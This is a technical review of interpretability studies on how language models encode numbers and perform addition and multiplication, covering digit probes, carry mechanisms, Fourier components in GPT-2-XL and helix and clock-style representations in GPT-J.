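To look for digits in the activations, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number from 1 to 2,000 on its own and saved the activation at its last token. They trained a separate probe for every layer, digit position and base. For digit i of the number x in base b, the probe is the matrix P that minimises

Σ |P h − circle_b(xᵢ)|², where circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

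Here h is the activation and xᵢ is the digit. The predicted digit is the angle of P h multiplied by b/2π. The researchers trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on the other 200, because a probe this large can fit its training numbers by chance.

About half of the numbers were above 999, and Llama 3 splits these into two tokens (1375 becomes 137 and 5). Accuracy was low in the earliest layers, before attention had combined the tokens, so Levy and Geva averaged their results from layer 3 onwards. They counted a number as correct only if the probes got every digit right.

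| Base | Digits in 1,999 | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 84% | 98% |
| 7 | 4 | 8% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| 13 | 3 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

In base 10, the probes recovered 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. Probes in every other base except 5 averaged below 20%. Base 2,000 probes, which treat the whole value as a position on one circle, recovered less than 1%. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the result rules out an exact value circle but not a rough one.

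The probes had to get every digit of a number right, which is harder in base 2, where a number has up to 11 digits. If each digit were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, about 17% of 11-digit numbers would be right. But the number of digits can't explain the low scores in base 13, which needs only three. The last digit in base 13 is the remainder after division by 13, and models may not store that remainder. Fu and colleagues found that a linear probe on GPT-2's number embeddings predicted the remainder after division by 10 almost perfectly, but scored at or near chance on the remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9.

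Levy and Geva note the high score in base 5 without explaining it. A calculation suggests that it requires more than separate codes for the decimal digits. Going from 310 to 315 changes the second-to-last base 5 digit from 2 to 3, while going from 370 to 375 changes it from 4 to 0. On a circle of five points, these are steps in different directions. The decimal units digit changes from 0 to 5 in both cases, so with separate digit codes, a linear probe's output would change by the same vector both times. At best, the probe could aim midway between the two possible answers, which would be right about half the time. The actual probes got all the base 5 digits right in 67% and 72% of cases, and in 98% at Mistral's best layer, so the activations must also contain something that depends on the tens and units together, such as a periodic component with T = 25.

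The digit probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words. When Levy and Geva applied Llama 3's probes to the words "zero" to "fifty" without further training, accuracy peaked at 68.6% in layer 14. This suggests the probes detect something more general than the appearance of the numerals.

A plot of the two strongest directions of variation at layer 2 is weaker evidence. The numbers 0 to 99 form one half circle and the larger numbers form another, with size increasing clockwise in both. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents the tens and hundreds digits on circles, but a curved number line would look much the same.

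### Turning one digit by half a circle

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" for every number from 0 to 999. At layer 3, they multiplied the part of the number's activation that lay along a digit probe's two directions by −19. Reversing the sign makes a half turn around the circle, which should change 375 to 325 when applied to the tens digit. They chose layer 3 because the probes were already accurate there and information about the number had probably not yet reached the last token, where the model forms its answer.

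The model gave exactly the predicted number in 15% of cases after edits to the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. Including near misses, in which the edited digit was off by one, raised the rates to 47%, 50% and 50%. For comparison, the researchers adapted Zhu and colleagues' linear edit to target a specific number, and it gave the exact result less than 1% of the time. A random number would be right 0.1% of the time.

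The 0.1% baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that the edit could produce any number from 0 to 999. A stricter baseline, which replaces the chosen digit with a random different one and keeps the other two, would be exactly right one time in nine (11%) and within one step of the target about 31% of the time. The exact scores are therefore good evidence that the probe's directions affect one digit at a time, but they barely distinguish a half turn from a random change to that digit. The near scores of about 50% are better evidence that the digit moves towards the predicted value. They are least informative for the hundreds digit, where any answer within 100 of the target seems to count as near.

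Levy and Geva attribute the low exact rate partly to redundant codes. For example, if Llama 3 also has a T = 2 component, a half turn on the units circle changes 375 to 370 but leaves the number marked as odd. To outweigh such copies, they raised the factor to 19, where the model was about to stop answering with numbers, so the edited activations were probably far from those the model normally produces. A probe that only partly matched the model's own directions would also give a low rate, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

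The results support the paper's conclusion that the digit circles influence the output but aren't the only code for numbers. The paper also calls the circles sufficient for arithmetic. The probes recover enough information for exact arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't show that Llama 3 adds with these circles, because adding 0 only requires the model to copy a number.

### Separate neurons for each digit of a sum

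In later experiments on addition, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025, *Modular Arithmetic*) looked for MLP neurons that specialise in one column of a sum. They ran 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers and scored each neuron for each column. A neuron scored highly for the units column if its activation was similar across sums with the same units digits, such as 7 + 1, and different when those digits changed. They then grouped the high-scoring neurons by column.

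The researchers then tested the groups by patching. Llama 3 8B normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. When they replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573, with the units digit of the other sum and the original tens and hundreds. The table shows how often a patch produced exactly the predicted answer in 200 additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
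|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These models write a three-digit answer as one token, so the tokenizer doesn't force them to work on digits separately. The patches are better evidence than the half turn that models use digits when they add, partly because the patches change the sum that the model gives and use activations that the model itself produced. But the patches are imprecise, since an average of about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the groups. The table gives results for the score threshold that worked best for each group.

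Baeumel and colleagues left carries out of these additions and tested them separately. They patched the units neurons with activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens. If the units neurons also passed on the carry, the original answer, 578, would become 582. The patch mostly raised the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The carry must therefore come from elsewhere in the model.

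### Carries and numbers longer than one token

Carries are awkward for language models because they run from right to left, while a model writes its answer from left to right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit depends on the units, because 7 + 5 produces a carry that passes through the tens.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models estimate the carry by looking only one column to the right. A carry into the hundreds never occurs when the tens digits add up to 8 or less, and always occurs when they add up to 10 or more. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, so looking one column over can't determine it. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, made most of their mistakes on the first digit in these cases. Probes also pointed to a short lookahead. While the two models produced the first digit, a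 probe could read the tens digit of the answer much better than the units digit, which it got right less than 24% of the time.

The rule predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, which the researchers say matches the models almost exactly. But this figure treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the predicted accuracy is about 95%. Depending on whether the prompt included a worked example, Mistral scored 94.6% or 97.5% and Gemma 97.1% or 98.0%. Three of these four scores are above 95%, so the models may get some information from the units. The results still show that sums of 9 are much harder for the models than other sums.

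Llama 3 seems to have the same weakness one token later. It writes the answer to 231234 + 124514 as two tokens, 355 and then 748, so it has to produce 355 before the lower three digits. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums such as 111382 + 111634, where a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. It did well when the carry started in the hundreds, the digit right after its first token.

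Tokenization may also affect which digit-like codes a model learns. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model that received numbers in three-digit pieces learned components for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and probes could read the remainders. The model that received most numbers as single tokens did not learn these components, and probes could not read the remainders.

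Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation of carry errors. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, writing the sum one digit at a time. In a two-dimensional map of its final-layer activations, the points cluster by the digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, they separate into strands by the incoming carry (0, 1 or 2).

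The researchers suggest that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9 and the units digits to 12, so the potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02 and the carry is 1. If noise lowers the estimate to 0.99, the carry becomes 0 and the answer starts with 3 instead of 4. In the map, the activations shift smoothly along a strand as the potential rises. Errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number.

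Both explanations predict difficulty when the tens digits add up to 9, but they differ on whether the units digits matter. The potential is 0.90 for 140 + 250 and 0.98 for 144 + 254. These sums should be equally hard for a model that looks only one column ahead, but noise should make 144 + 254 harder.

The carry potential also weakens Levy and Geva's initial argument from errors. It is the rough size of everything to the right of a column, so noise in a magnitude estimate can change a single digit and make the answer wrong by exactly 10 or 100. Errors in a single digit show that a model doesn't simply get its answer by rounding one position on a number line, but it may still use a number line to work out the carries.

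Researchers have found it easier to read carries than to control them. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that could read the carry into and out of each column, but steering along the probe directions did not change the carries as predicted. Dalton then used a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems. On 64 test pairs, this produced the full predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the finished model and 1.6% in a version from an earlier stage of training. Patching whole activations never produced the full predicted answer. The model may spread the carry over many tokens or store it non-linearly, or the edits may have been in the wrong place. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which follows multi-digit addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct,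 uses only probes and similar readouts, and acknowledges that these don't show what the model uses.

### Digits and carries in multiplication

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on several products, and the carries can be much larger than 1. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers, first showing it the intermediate steps and then removing them a few tokens at a time. The finished model got every test problem right without writing any steps. The same architecture and a 12-layer version each got less than 1% right when trained only on questions and answers.

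The successful model arranged the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The even digits are in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6 around their pentagon. Each digit is directly opposite the one that differs from it by 5, so 0 is opposite 5 and 2 is opposite 7. The pentagons come from a T = 5 component, and the gap between them comes from a T = 2 component. Adding 5 to a digit moves it to the other pentagon, which changes whether it is odd or even but not its place on the T = 5 circle.

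Bai and colleagues fitted the digits with a constant and components for T = 10, 5 and 2. The median R² was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the final activations. Because there are only ten digits, these terms would reach an average R² of about 0.56 even on random values, so the fit to the embeddings is moderate evidence and the fit to the final activations is strong evidence. The unsuccessful model's final activations had no obvious pattern.

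The successful model also encoded the running total for each column as a magnitude that a linear probe could read. This total is the sum of the digit products and the carry from earlier columns. Dividing it by 10 gives the next carry, and the remainder is the digit to write. A two-layer model trained without any intermediate steps reached 99% accuracy when the researchers added an objective that rewarded it for encoding the running total. A digit code and a linear magnitude therefore both seem to be useful for the same calculation.

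In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) got a six-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers by putting a space between digits. Their best run reached 89% accuracy, and two others reached 80% and 78%. A single run without spaces reached 1%. The model predicts each answer digit at the space before it. The researchers suggest that spaces help because the space token doesn't have to represent a digit itself.

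At these spaces, the carry into the column appears as an angle on a ring. In the thousands column, which the researchers examined most closely, the points are ordered around the ring by carry, from 0 to 30. After the last layer, the points group by the digit the model is about to write. The ring seems to cover the range of carries once instead of repeating every ten, so it resembles a bent magnitude line more than a periodic component.

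To test whether the model uses the ring, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems with different carries into a column, matching them on the sum of the digit products in that column. They copied the activation at the space from one problem to the other. For the thousands digit, patching after the fifth of the six layers produced the digit predicted from the new carry in 84% of cases. When they varied the difference between the two carries in another test, the digit shifted by the predicted amount 95% to 100% of the time. Patches worked only partly for the next three columns, where the model still seemed to hold some of the carry at the space before the neighbouring digit. Most pairs had the same column sum, so the patch could have transferred either the carry or the column's full total, and the experiment can't show which one the ring represents.

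## Periodic components in GPT-2-XL's addition

Levy and Geva's results hint at periodic components in two ways. Llama 3 missed by multiples of 10, and the base 5 probes succeeded. Zhou and colleagues had already looked for such components directly by studying how GPT-2-XL adds. OpenAI released this model in 2019, with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its tokenizer has a token for each whole number from 0 to 520, so the researchers used pairs of numbers from 0 to 260 to make every sum a single token too. They put each pair into one of five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", which gave about 34,000 questions.

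They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, training the existing model further on 27,400 of these questions. After 50 passes through them, it answered 99.74% of 3,420 held-out test questions correctly, missing about nine. Most of the study's results are for this fine-tuned model.

### What each layer adds to the scores

The logit lens applies GPT-2-XL's output matrix, which turns the final activation into logits, to the contribution of each attention block or MLP separately. The resulting scores show which numbers' logits each block raises or lowers. This split is approximate because the paper's formulas leave out a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies just before the output matrix.

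Zhou and colleagues first applied it to the running total after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number was rarely the correct sum but was often within 10 of it, and later layers corrected the error. The researchers take this as a sign that the model calculates the sum instead of recalling it, because earlier work on recalled facts had found a single MLP that maps a country straight to its capital. This is only suggestive, since a model could also assemble a memorised answer over several layers. The model's accuracy on held-out pairs is better evidence of calculation.

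Next they plotted the scores from each block for 15 + 93, with the possible answers on one axis and the layers on the other. Many blocks produced stripes. The MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, including the correct answer, 108. The attention block in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Most of the MLPs also raised the scores of numbers near 108. The researchers call raising the scores of nearby numbers "approximation" and raising the scores of numbers with the same remainder "classification".

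### From stripes to a spectrum

To measure the stripes, Zhou and colleagues applied a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of values as a sum of waves. Here the list is one block's scores for the numbers 0 to 520, in order. If s(n) is the score for the number n, the transform finds the constant c and the weights aₖ and bₖ in

s(n) = c + Σ [aₖ cos(2πkn/520) + bₖ sin(2πkn/520)], for k from 1 to 260

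Wave k has a period of 520/k. Wave 1 rises and falls once over the whole range, wave 52 repeats every 10 numbers, wave 104 every 5 and wave 260 every 2. The two weights together set the wave's strength and the numbers at which it peaks.

The researchers averaged the spectra over all the test questions and the last 15 layers. Among the waves with short periods, those with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were much stronger than the rest. These peaks appeared in both the MLPs and the attention blocks. The MLPs also had strong waves with long periods, which were much weaker in the attention blocks. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the peaks, because a model fine-tuned on a bare format such as "15,93+" showed the same ones.

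A wave with T = 2.5 makes two full turns every five numbers, so it has the same value at 3, 8 and 13, and its value at any whole number depends only on the remainder after division by 5. Any pattern over the whole numbers that repeats every five numbers is a mixture of a constant, a T = 5 wave and a T = 2.5 wave. A wave with T = 3.33 makes three turns every ten numbers. A peak at this period appeared alongside the others when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, where the model reached only 74.58% accuracy.

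These peaks are weaker evidence than they look. A block's scores are its output multiplied by the output matrix, which in GPT-2 is also the embedding matrix. The researchers also found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings. Multiplying such a matrix by almost any vector gives striped scores, even if the block that produced the vector did nothing useful for addition. But an arbitrary vector would not make the stripes line up with the correct answer, as they do in layers 33 and 40. Nor would it explain why long waves are strong in the MLPs and weak in the attention blocks.

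### How a few waves pick out 108

For the sum 15 + 93, Zhou and colleagues added up the five strongest waves in the model's final logits. The total was highest at 108, so these five waves were enough to give the correct answer.

As an idealised example, suppose the four short waves have equal strength and all peak exactly at 108. The table gives each wave's height at some nearby numbers.

| Number | T = 2 | T = 2.5 | T = 5 | T = 10 | Sum |
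|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 103 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 106 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 107 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.69 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 109 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.69 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short waves clearly separate 108 from its neighbours, but they give the same total to every number that ends in 8, including 98 and 118. A long wave has to break the tie, which it does if it peaks anywhere between 103 and 113, closer to 108 than to 98 or 118. Its peak can therefore be off by up to 5. Without the short waves, it could be off by only 0.5.

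The long wave needs to be strong because a wave with a period of 520 falls by less than 1% of its strength between 108 and 118, so a little noise could lead the model to the wrong number. Waves of intermediate length, such as T = 100, would separate the two numbers more clearly.

Zhou and colleagues tested the two ends of the range of periods by keeping only one wave in the output of every block. With only the T = 2 wave, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the T = 520 wave, the answer was exactly right about 3.5% of the time, and the answers followed a bell curve around the correct sum.

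### Removing the long or the short waves

The main test of whether GPT-2-XL uses these waves is a set of ablations on the full test set. The researchers drew the line at wave 50, which has a period of 10.4. Everything longer counts as low frequency, including T = 20 and T = 100. The T = 10 wave falls just inside the high-frequency group. For each block's output x, a filter finds the vector y that minimises

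|x − y|², subject to the scores Wy containing none of the chosen waves

where W is the output matrix. The solution is a linear projection, which removes certain directions from the output and leaves the rest untouched. Without any filter, accuracy was 99.7%.

| Filtered blocks | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
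| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When the MLPs lost their long waves, the model's answers were wrong by 10, 50 or 100, so the units digit stayed correct. When the attention blocks lost their short waves, all the errors were smaller than 6. Both results fit the idealised example, where the short waves alone don't distinguish 108 from 98 or 158.

The size of the edit can't explain the pattern. By the filter's definition, removing the long waves takes away about 100 of the 1,600 directions in a GPT-2-XL activation, while removing the short waves takes away about 420. Yet the MLPs lost far more accuracy when the long waves were removed. Removing the short waves did little damage to the MLPs and much more to the attention blocks, so general disruption is an unlikely cause.

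Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and the attention blocks mainly work out its remainders. The table supports this division only as a matter of degree. If the losses from removing short waves added up, filtering both kinds of block would leave about 77% accuracy, but it left 27.1%. The MLPs must therefore hold some remainder information that makes up for part of the loss when the attention blocks are filtered. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers. The attention blocks must likewise hold some information about size, because removing long waves from them as well as from the MLPs reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 5.9%. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues credited the approximation to the MLPs alone. The published version adds a contribution from attention, which fits these numbers better.

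The filters also don't show where the model computes the remainders. An MLP could compute the remainder at an earlier token, such as the full stop after "93", and an attention block could then copy it to the last token. The ablation would give the same result as if the attention block had done the addition itself.

### Pre-trained number embeddings

GPT-2-XL's number embeddings had periodic components before the model learned addition. Zhou and colleagues computed the spectrum of the embeddings for 0 to 520 and found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 both before and after fine-tuning. RoBERTa and Phi-2, two other pre-trained models, had similar peaks.

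The researchers then trained a GPT-2-XL network from random weights, using only the addition questions. After 500 passes through the data, it answered 94.44% of the test questions correctly. Its embeddings and the outputs of its blocks had no peaks at short periods, and the MLP in layer 40 determined the answer almost by itself. Every wrong answer was within 2 of the correct sum, and many were off by exactly 1.

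A noisy number line would produce these errors. The network can still add numbers up to 260 fairly well without periodic components. Its accuracy is much higher than the under 20% that Kantamneni and Tegmark got by adding positions on GPT-J's number line, perhaps because this network only had to learn addition and could devote its activations to the size of the answer. The periodic components would then account for the last few percentage points of GPT-2-XL's accuracy.

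The difference was larger in GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Trained from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. The researchers then gave it the token embeddings from the pre-trained GPT-2-small, froze them so training could not change them, and set all the other weights at random. This version reached 100% and learned much faster. They got the same result from each of five random starting points. The outputs of most blocks in the network with frozen embeddings also had the familiar peaks.

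This experiment shows that pre-trained number embeddings make addition much easier to learn. It doesn't show that the periodic components are the reason, because the embeddings carry other information too. In a map of GPT-2's embeddings, for example, numbers clustered by size as well as by whether they were multiples of 10. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, freezing the embeddings probably also gave the network a ready-made way to score answers. If so, the peaks in its block outputs come partly from that matrix.

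A cleaner test would give a network the waves and nothing else from pre-training. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *FoNE*, which builds number embeddings directly from sine and cosine waves. On the addition of six-digit decimals, a model with these embeddings reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 of the training data needed by models that split numbers into word pieces or single digits. Part of the gain may come from fitting each number into one token, but the result is good evidence that periodic components are a useful input for addition. It is still unknown how much of GPT-2-small's jump from 53.95% to 100% accuracy came from them.

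The lack of peaks in networks trained from scratch may also depend on how they were trained. Fu and colleagues trained networks with 300 million parameters on sums up to 999, with each number as a single token. They tried two optimizers (rules for updating a network's weights) and trained two networks with each, from different random starting points. With Muon, the embeddings developed peaks, but at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, the optimizer that Zhou and colleagues used, one network eventually learned to add pairs it had not trained on and the other never did. Fu and colleagues also compared spectra with probes and found that embeddings can have a peak at a period without a usable code for the remainder after division by that period, which is a further reason for caution about RoBERTa and Phi-2.

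### Models without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may have changed how GPT-2-XL adds, so Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that they had not fine-tuned, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Neither could do the task from the question alone, so each prompt included four solved examples. In the last 15 layers of both models, the scores from the MLPs and attention blocks had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

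In an independent analysis of GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark computed the spectrum of its activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. GPT-J's output matrix can't have created these peaks, because the analysis used the activations themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the earlier results on larger models as preliminary. This seems fair, because Zhou and colleagues relied on spectra and errors for GPT-J and Phi-2, without the filter ablations that provide causal evidence for GPT-2-XL. The experiments that fit a helix to GPT-J's activations supply some of the missing causal evidence.

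Companies don't release the activations of closed models, so the researchers could examine only these models' answers. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 the questions without any solved examples and counted how many of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10.

| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Errors that were multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4 | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 4 | 73% |
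| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | 0 | 87% |

If the units digits of wrong answers were random, only about 10% of the errors would be multiples of 10. The results are therefore strong evidence that these models get the units digit right even when they get the rest wrong. Their errors resemble those GPT-2-XL made after the long-period components were removed from its MLPs, so the researchers suggest that closed models also rely on periodic components.

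But errors like these can't show which code a model uses, because a model that stores separate digits, as Levy and Geva argued Llama 3 8B does, would also make them. They found that most wrong answers had only one wrong digit, but this doesn't distinguish the two codes either. A miss of 10 changes only the tens digit nine times out of ten, and a miss of 20 does so eight times out of ten. A model that represents short-period components accurately but magnitude poorly would therefore also get a single digit wrong in most cases. GPT-4 also seldom makes mistakes on sums this small, so its 100% probably describes few errors.

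Later work supports the split between attention and MLPs less well than it supports the peaks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that the Fourier components are only part of a more complex mechanism, and note that Zhou and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on arithmetic. They examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning. They replaced each block's output with its output on a different arithmetic question and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The MLPs mattered more than the attention heads. Only a few heads had a large effect, and each copied information from one of the numbers or from the operator to the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that the MLPs in GPT-J contribute most of the direct effect on the answer's logit.

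These results don't contradict the ablations in GPT-2-XL, which removed particular waves, not whole blocks. They suggest that attention contributes less to producing the remainders in other models. The difference could come from the fine-tuning or from GPT-2-XL itself. Ablating the same waves in GPT-2-XL before fine-tuning, with solved examples in the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

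Zhou and colleagues say their main limitation is the size of their dataset, because the largest single-token number in GPT-2-XL restricted them to inputs of up to 260. A spectrum over the numbers 0 to 520 also can't show a wave that repeats every 1,000 numbers, which a model could use to tell hundreds digits apart. The researchers expect other models to use the same kind of components for larger numbers, possibly as part of a more complicated strategy.

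## Helices and clock-style addition in GPT-J

The idea that GPT-J adds by turning angles came from work on much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to find the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the other 70%. By then it must have had a general method, which the researchers reconstructed from its weights.

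### Adding two angles

The network's embeddings place each number on a few circles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle α = 2πa/T, and the embedding holds its two coordinates, cos α and sin α. A second number b sits at the angle β. Their sum belongs at α + β, but the network can't add the angles directly, because it holds only the coordinates. Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

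cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Take the last digit of 8 + 7 as an example, using a T = 10 circle. The 8 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951), and the 7 is at 252 degrees, with coordinates (−0.309, −0.951). The identities give

cos(α + β) = 0.309 × (−0.309) − (−0.951) × (−0.951) = −1

sin(α + β) = (−0.951) × (−0.309) + 0.309 × (−0.951) = 0

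The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, which is the place for 5, and 15 does end in 5.

The network then has to turn this point into a score for every possible answer. If a candidate c sits at the angle γ, its score is

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

The values cos γ and sin γ are the same for every question, so the output weights can store them, and each score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. In the example, 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, and 0, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. People add the same way when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1.

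One circle barely separates 113 possible answers. If it goes round once in 113 steps, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues used five circles, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns over the same 113 steps. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, while each neighbour scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the network weighted the circles equally, the correct answer would total 5 and each neighbour about −2.

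The researchers tested this account by editing the network. According to their analysis, the output weights use only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the network's loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answers more probability. Removing them raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73). This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers from circles for the sum, but weaker evidence about how it forms the products in the identities.

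### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm multiplies values derived from a by values derived from b. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from each token by a weight that depends on the tokens. An MLP in these networks has no such multiplication. It takes weighted sums of its inputs and sets any negative sums to zero.

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention weights so that the network paid equal attention to both numbers whatever they were. These networks still learned the task, using a method the researchers named the Pizza algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle:

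midpoint = cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. For 8 + 7 on the T = 10 circle, it is at 270 degrees. For 2 + 3, which also ends in 5, it is at 90 degrees, on the same line but across the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza, and the network has to map both to the same answer.

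Absolute values solve this, and an MLP can produce an absolute value from two neurons. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so a few absolute values are enough to double the midpoint's angle and recover the angle of the sum. The score for candidate c is then

|cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

This is the Clock score with an extra factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. The factor is zero when the numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, the midpoint of 2 and 7 is the centre of the T = 10 circle, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 8, although the sums end in 9 and 1. A network can work around this by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

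The extra factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. That network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. When the researchers varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, networks above a certain threshold mostly learned the Clock and those below it mostly learned the Pizza.

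Later researchers dispute this division. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, one of each type, looking at the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The logits also depended on the difference between the numbers, and not only in Pizza networks. The researchers conclude that the Clock as described is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that different architectures learn a single algorithm.

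The circles themselves are less controversial, although they aren't universal. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes circular embeddings as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But when Zhong and colleagues applied a strict criterion to their own networks, only 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

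Both algorithms start with circular representations of a and b and end with a circular representation of the sum, so finding these representations in a larger model doesn't show which algorithm it uses.

### Fitting a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same circles in models trained on ordinary text. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, whose neurons are simpler to interpret.

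In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni gives a reason for adding a line to the circles, which is that a model could hardly tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic components alone. The resulting generalized helix represents the activation for a number a, at a given layer, as

h(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

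where C is a matrix with nine columns, one for each entry of B(a). The periods 2, 5 and 10 are the ones that peaked in GPT-J's spectrum, which also had many strong long periods. The researchers chose 100 from among those partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at 2 was fragile, since it appeared for the numbers 0 to 359 and vanished when they added one more number. They kept this period because it proved useful in the later patching and neuron experiments.

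To find C at each layer, the researchers reduced the activation at the token for a to 100 principal components. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts those components from the nine entries of B(a), and converted that matrix back to GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions.

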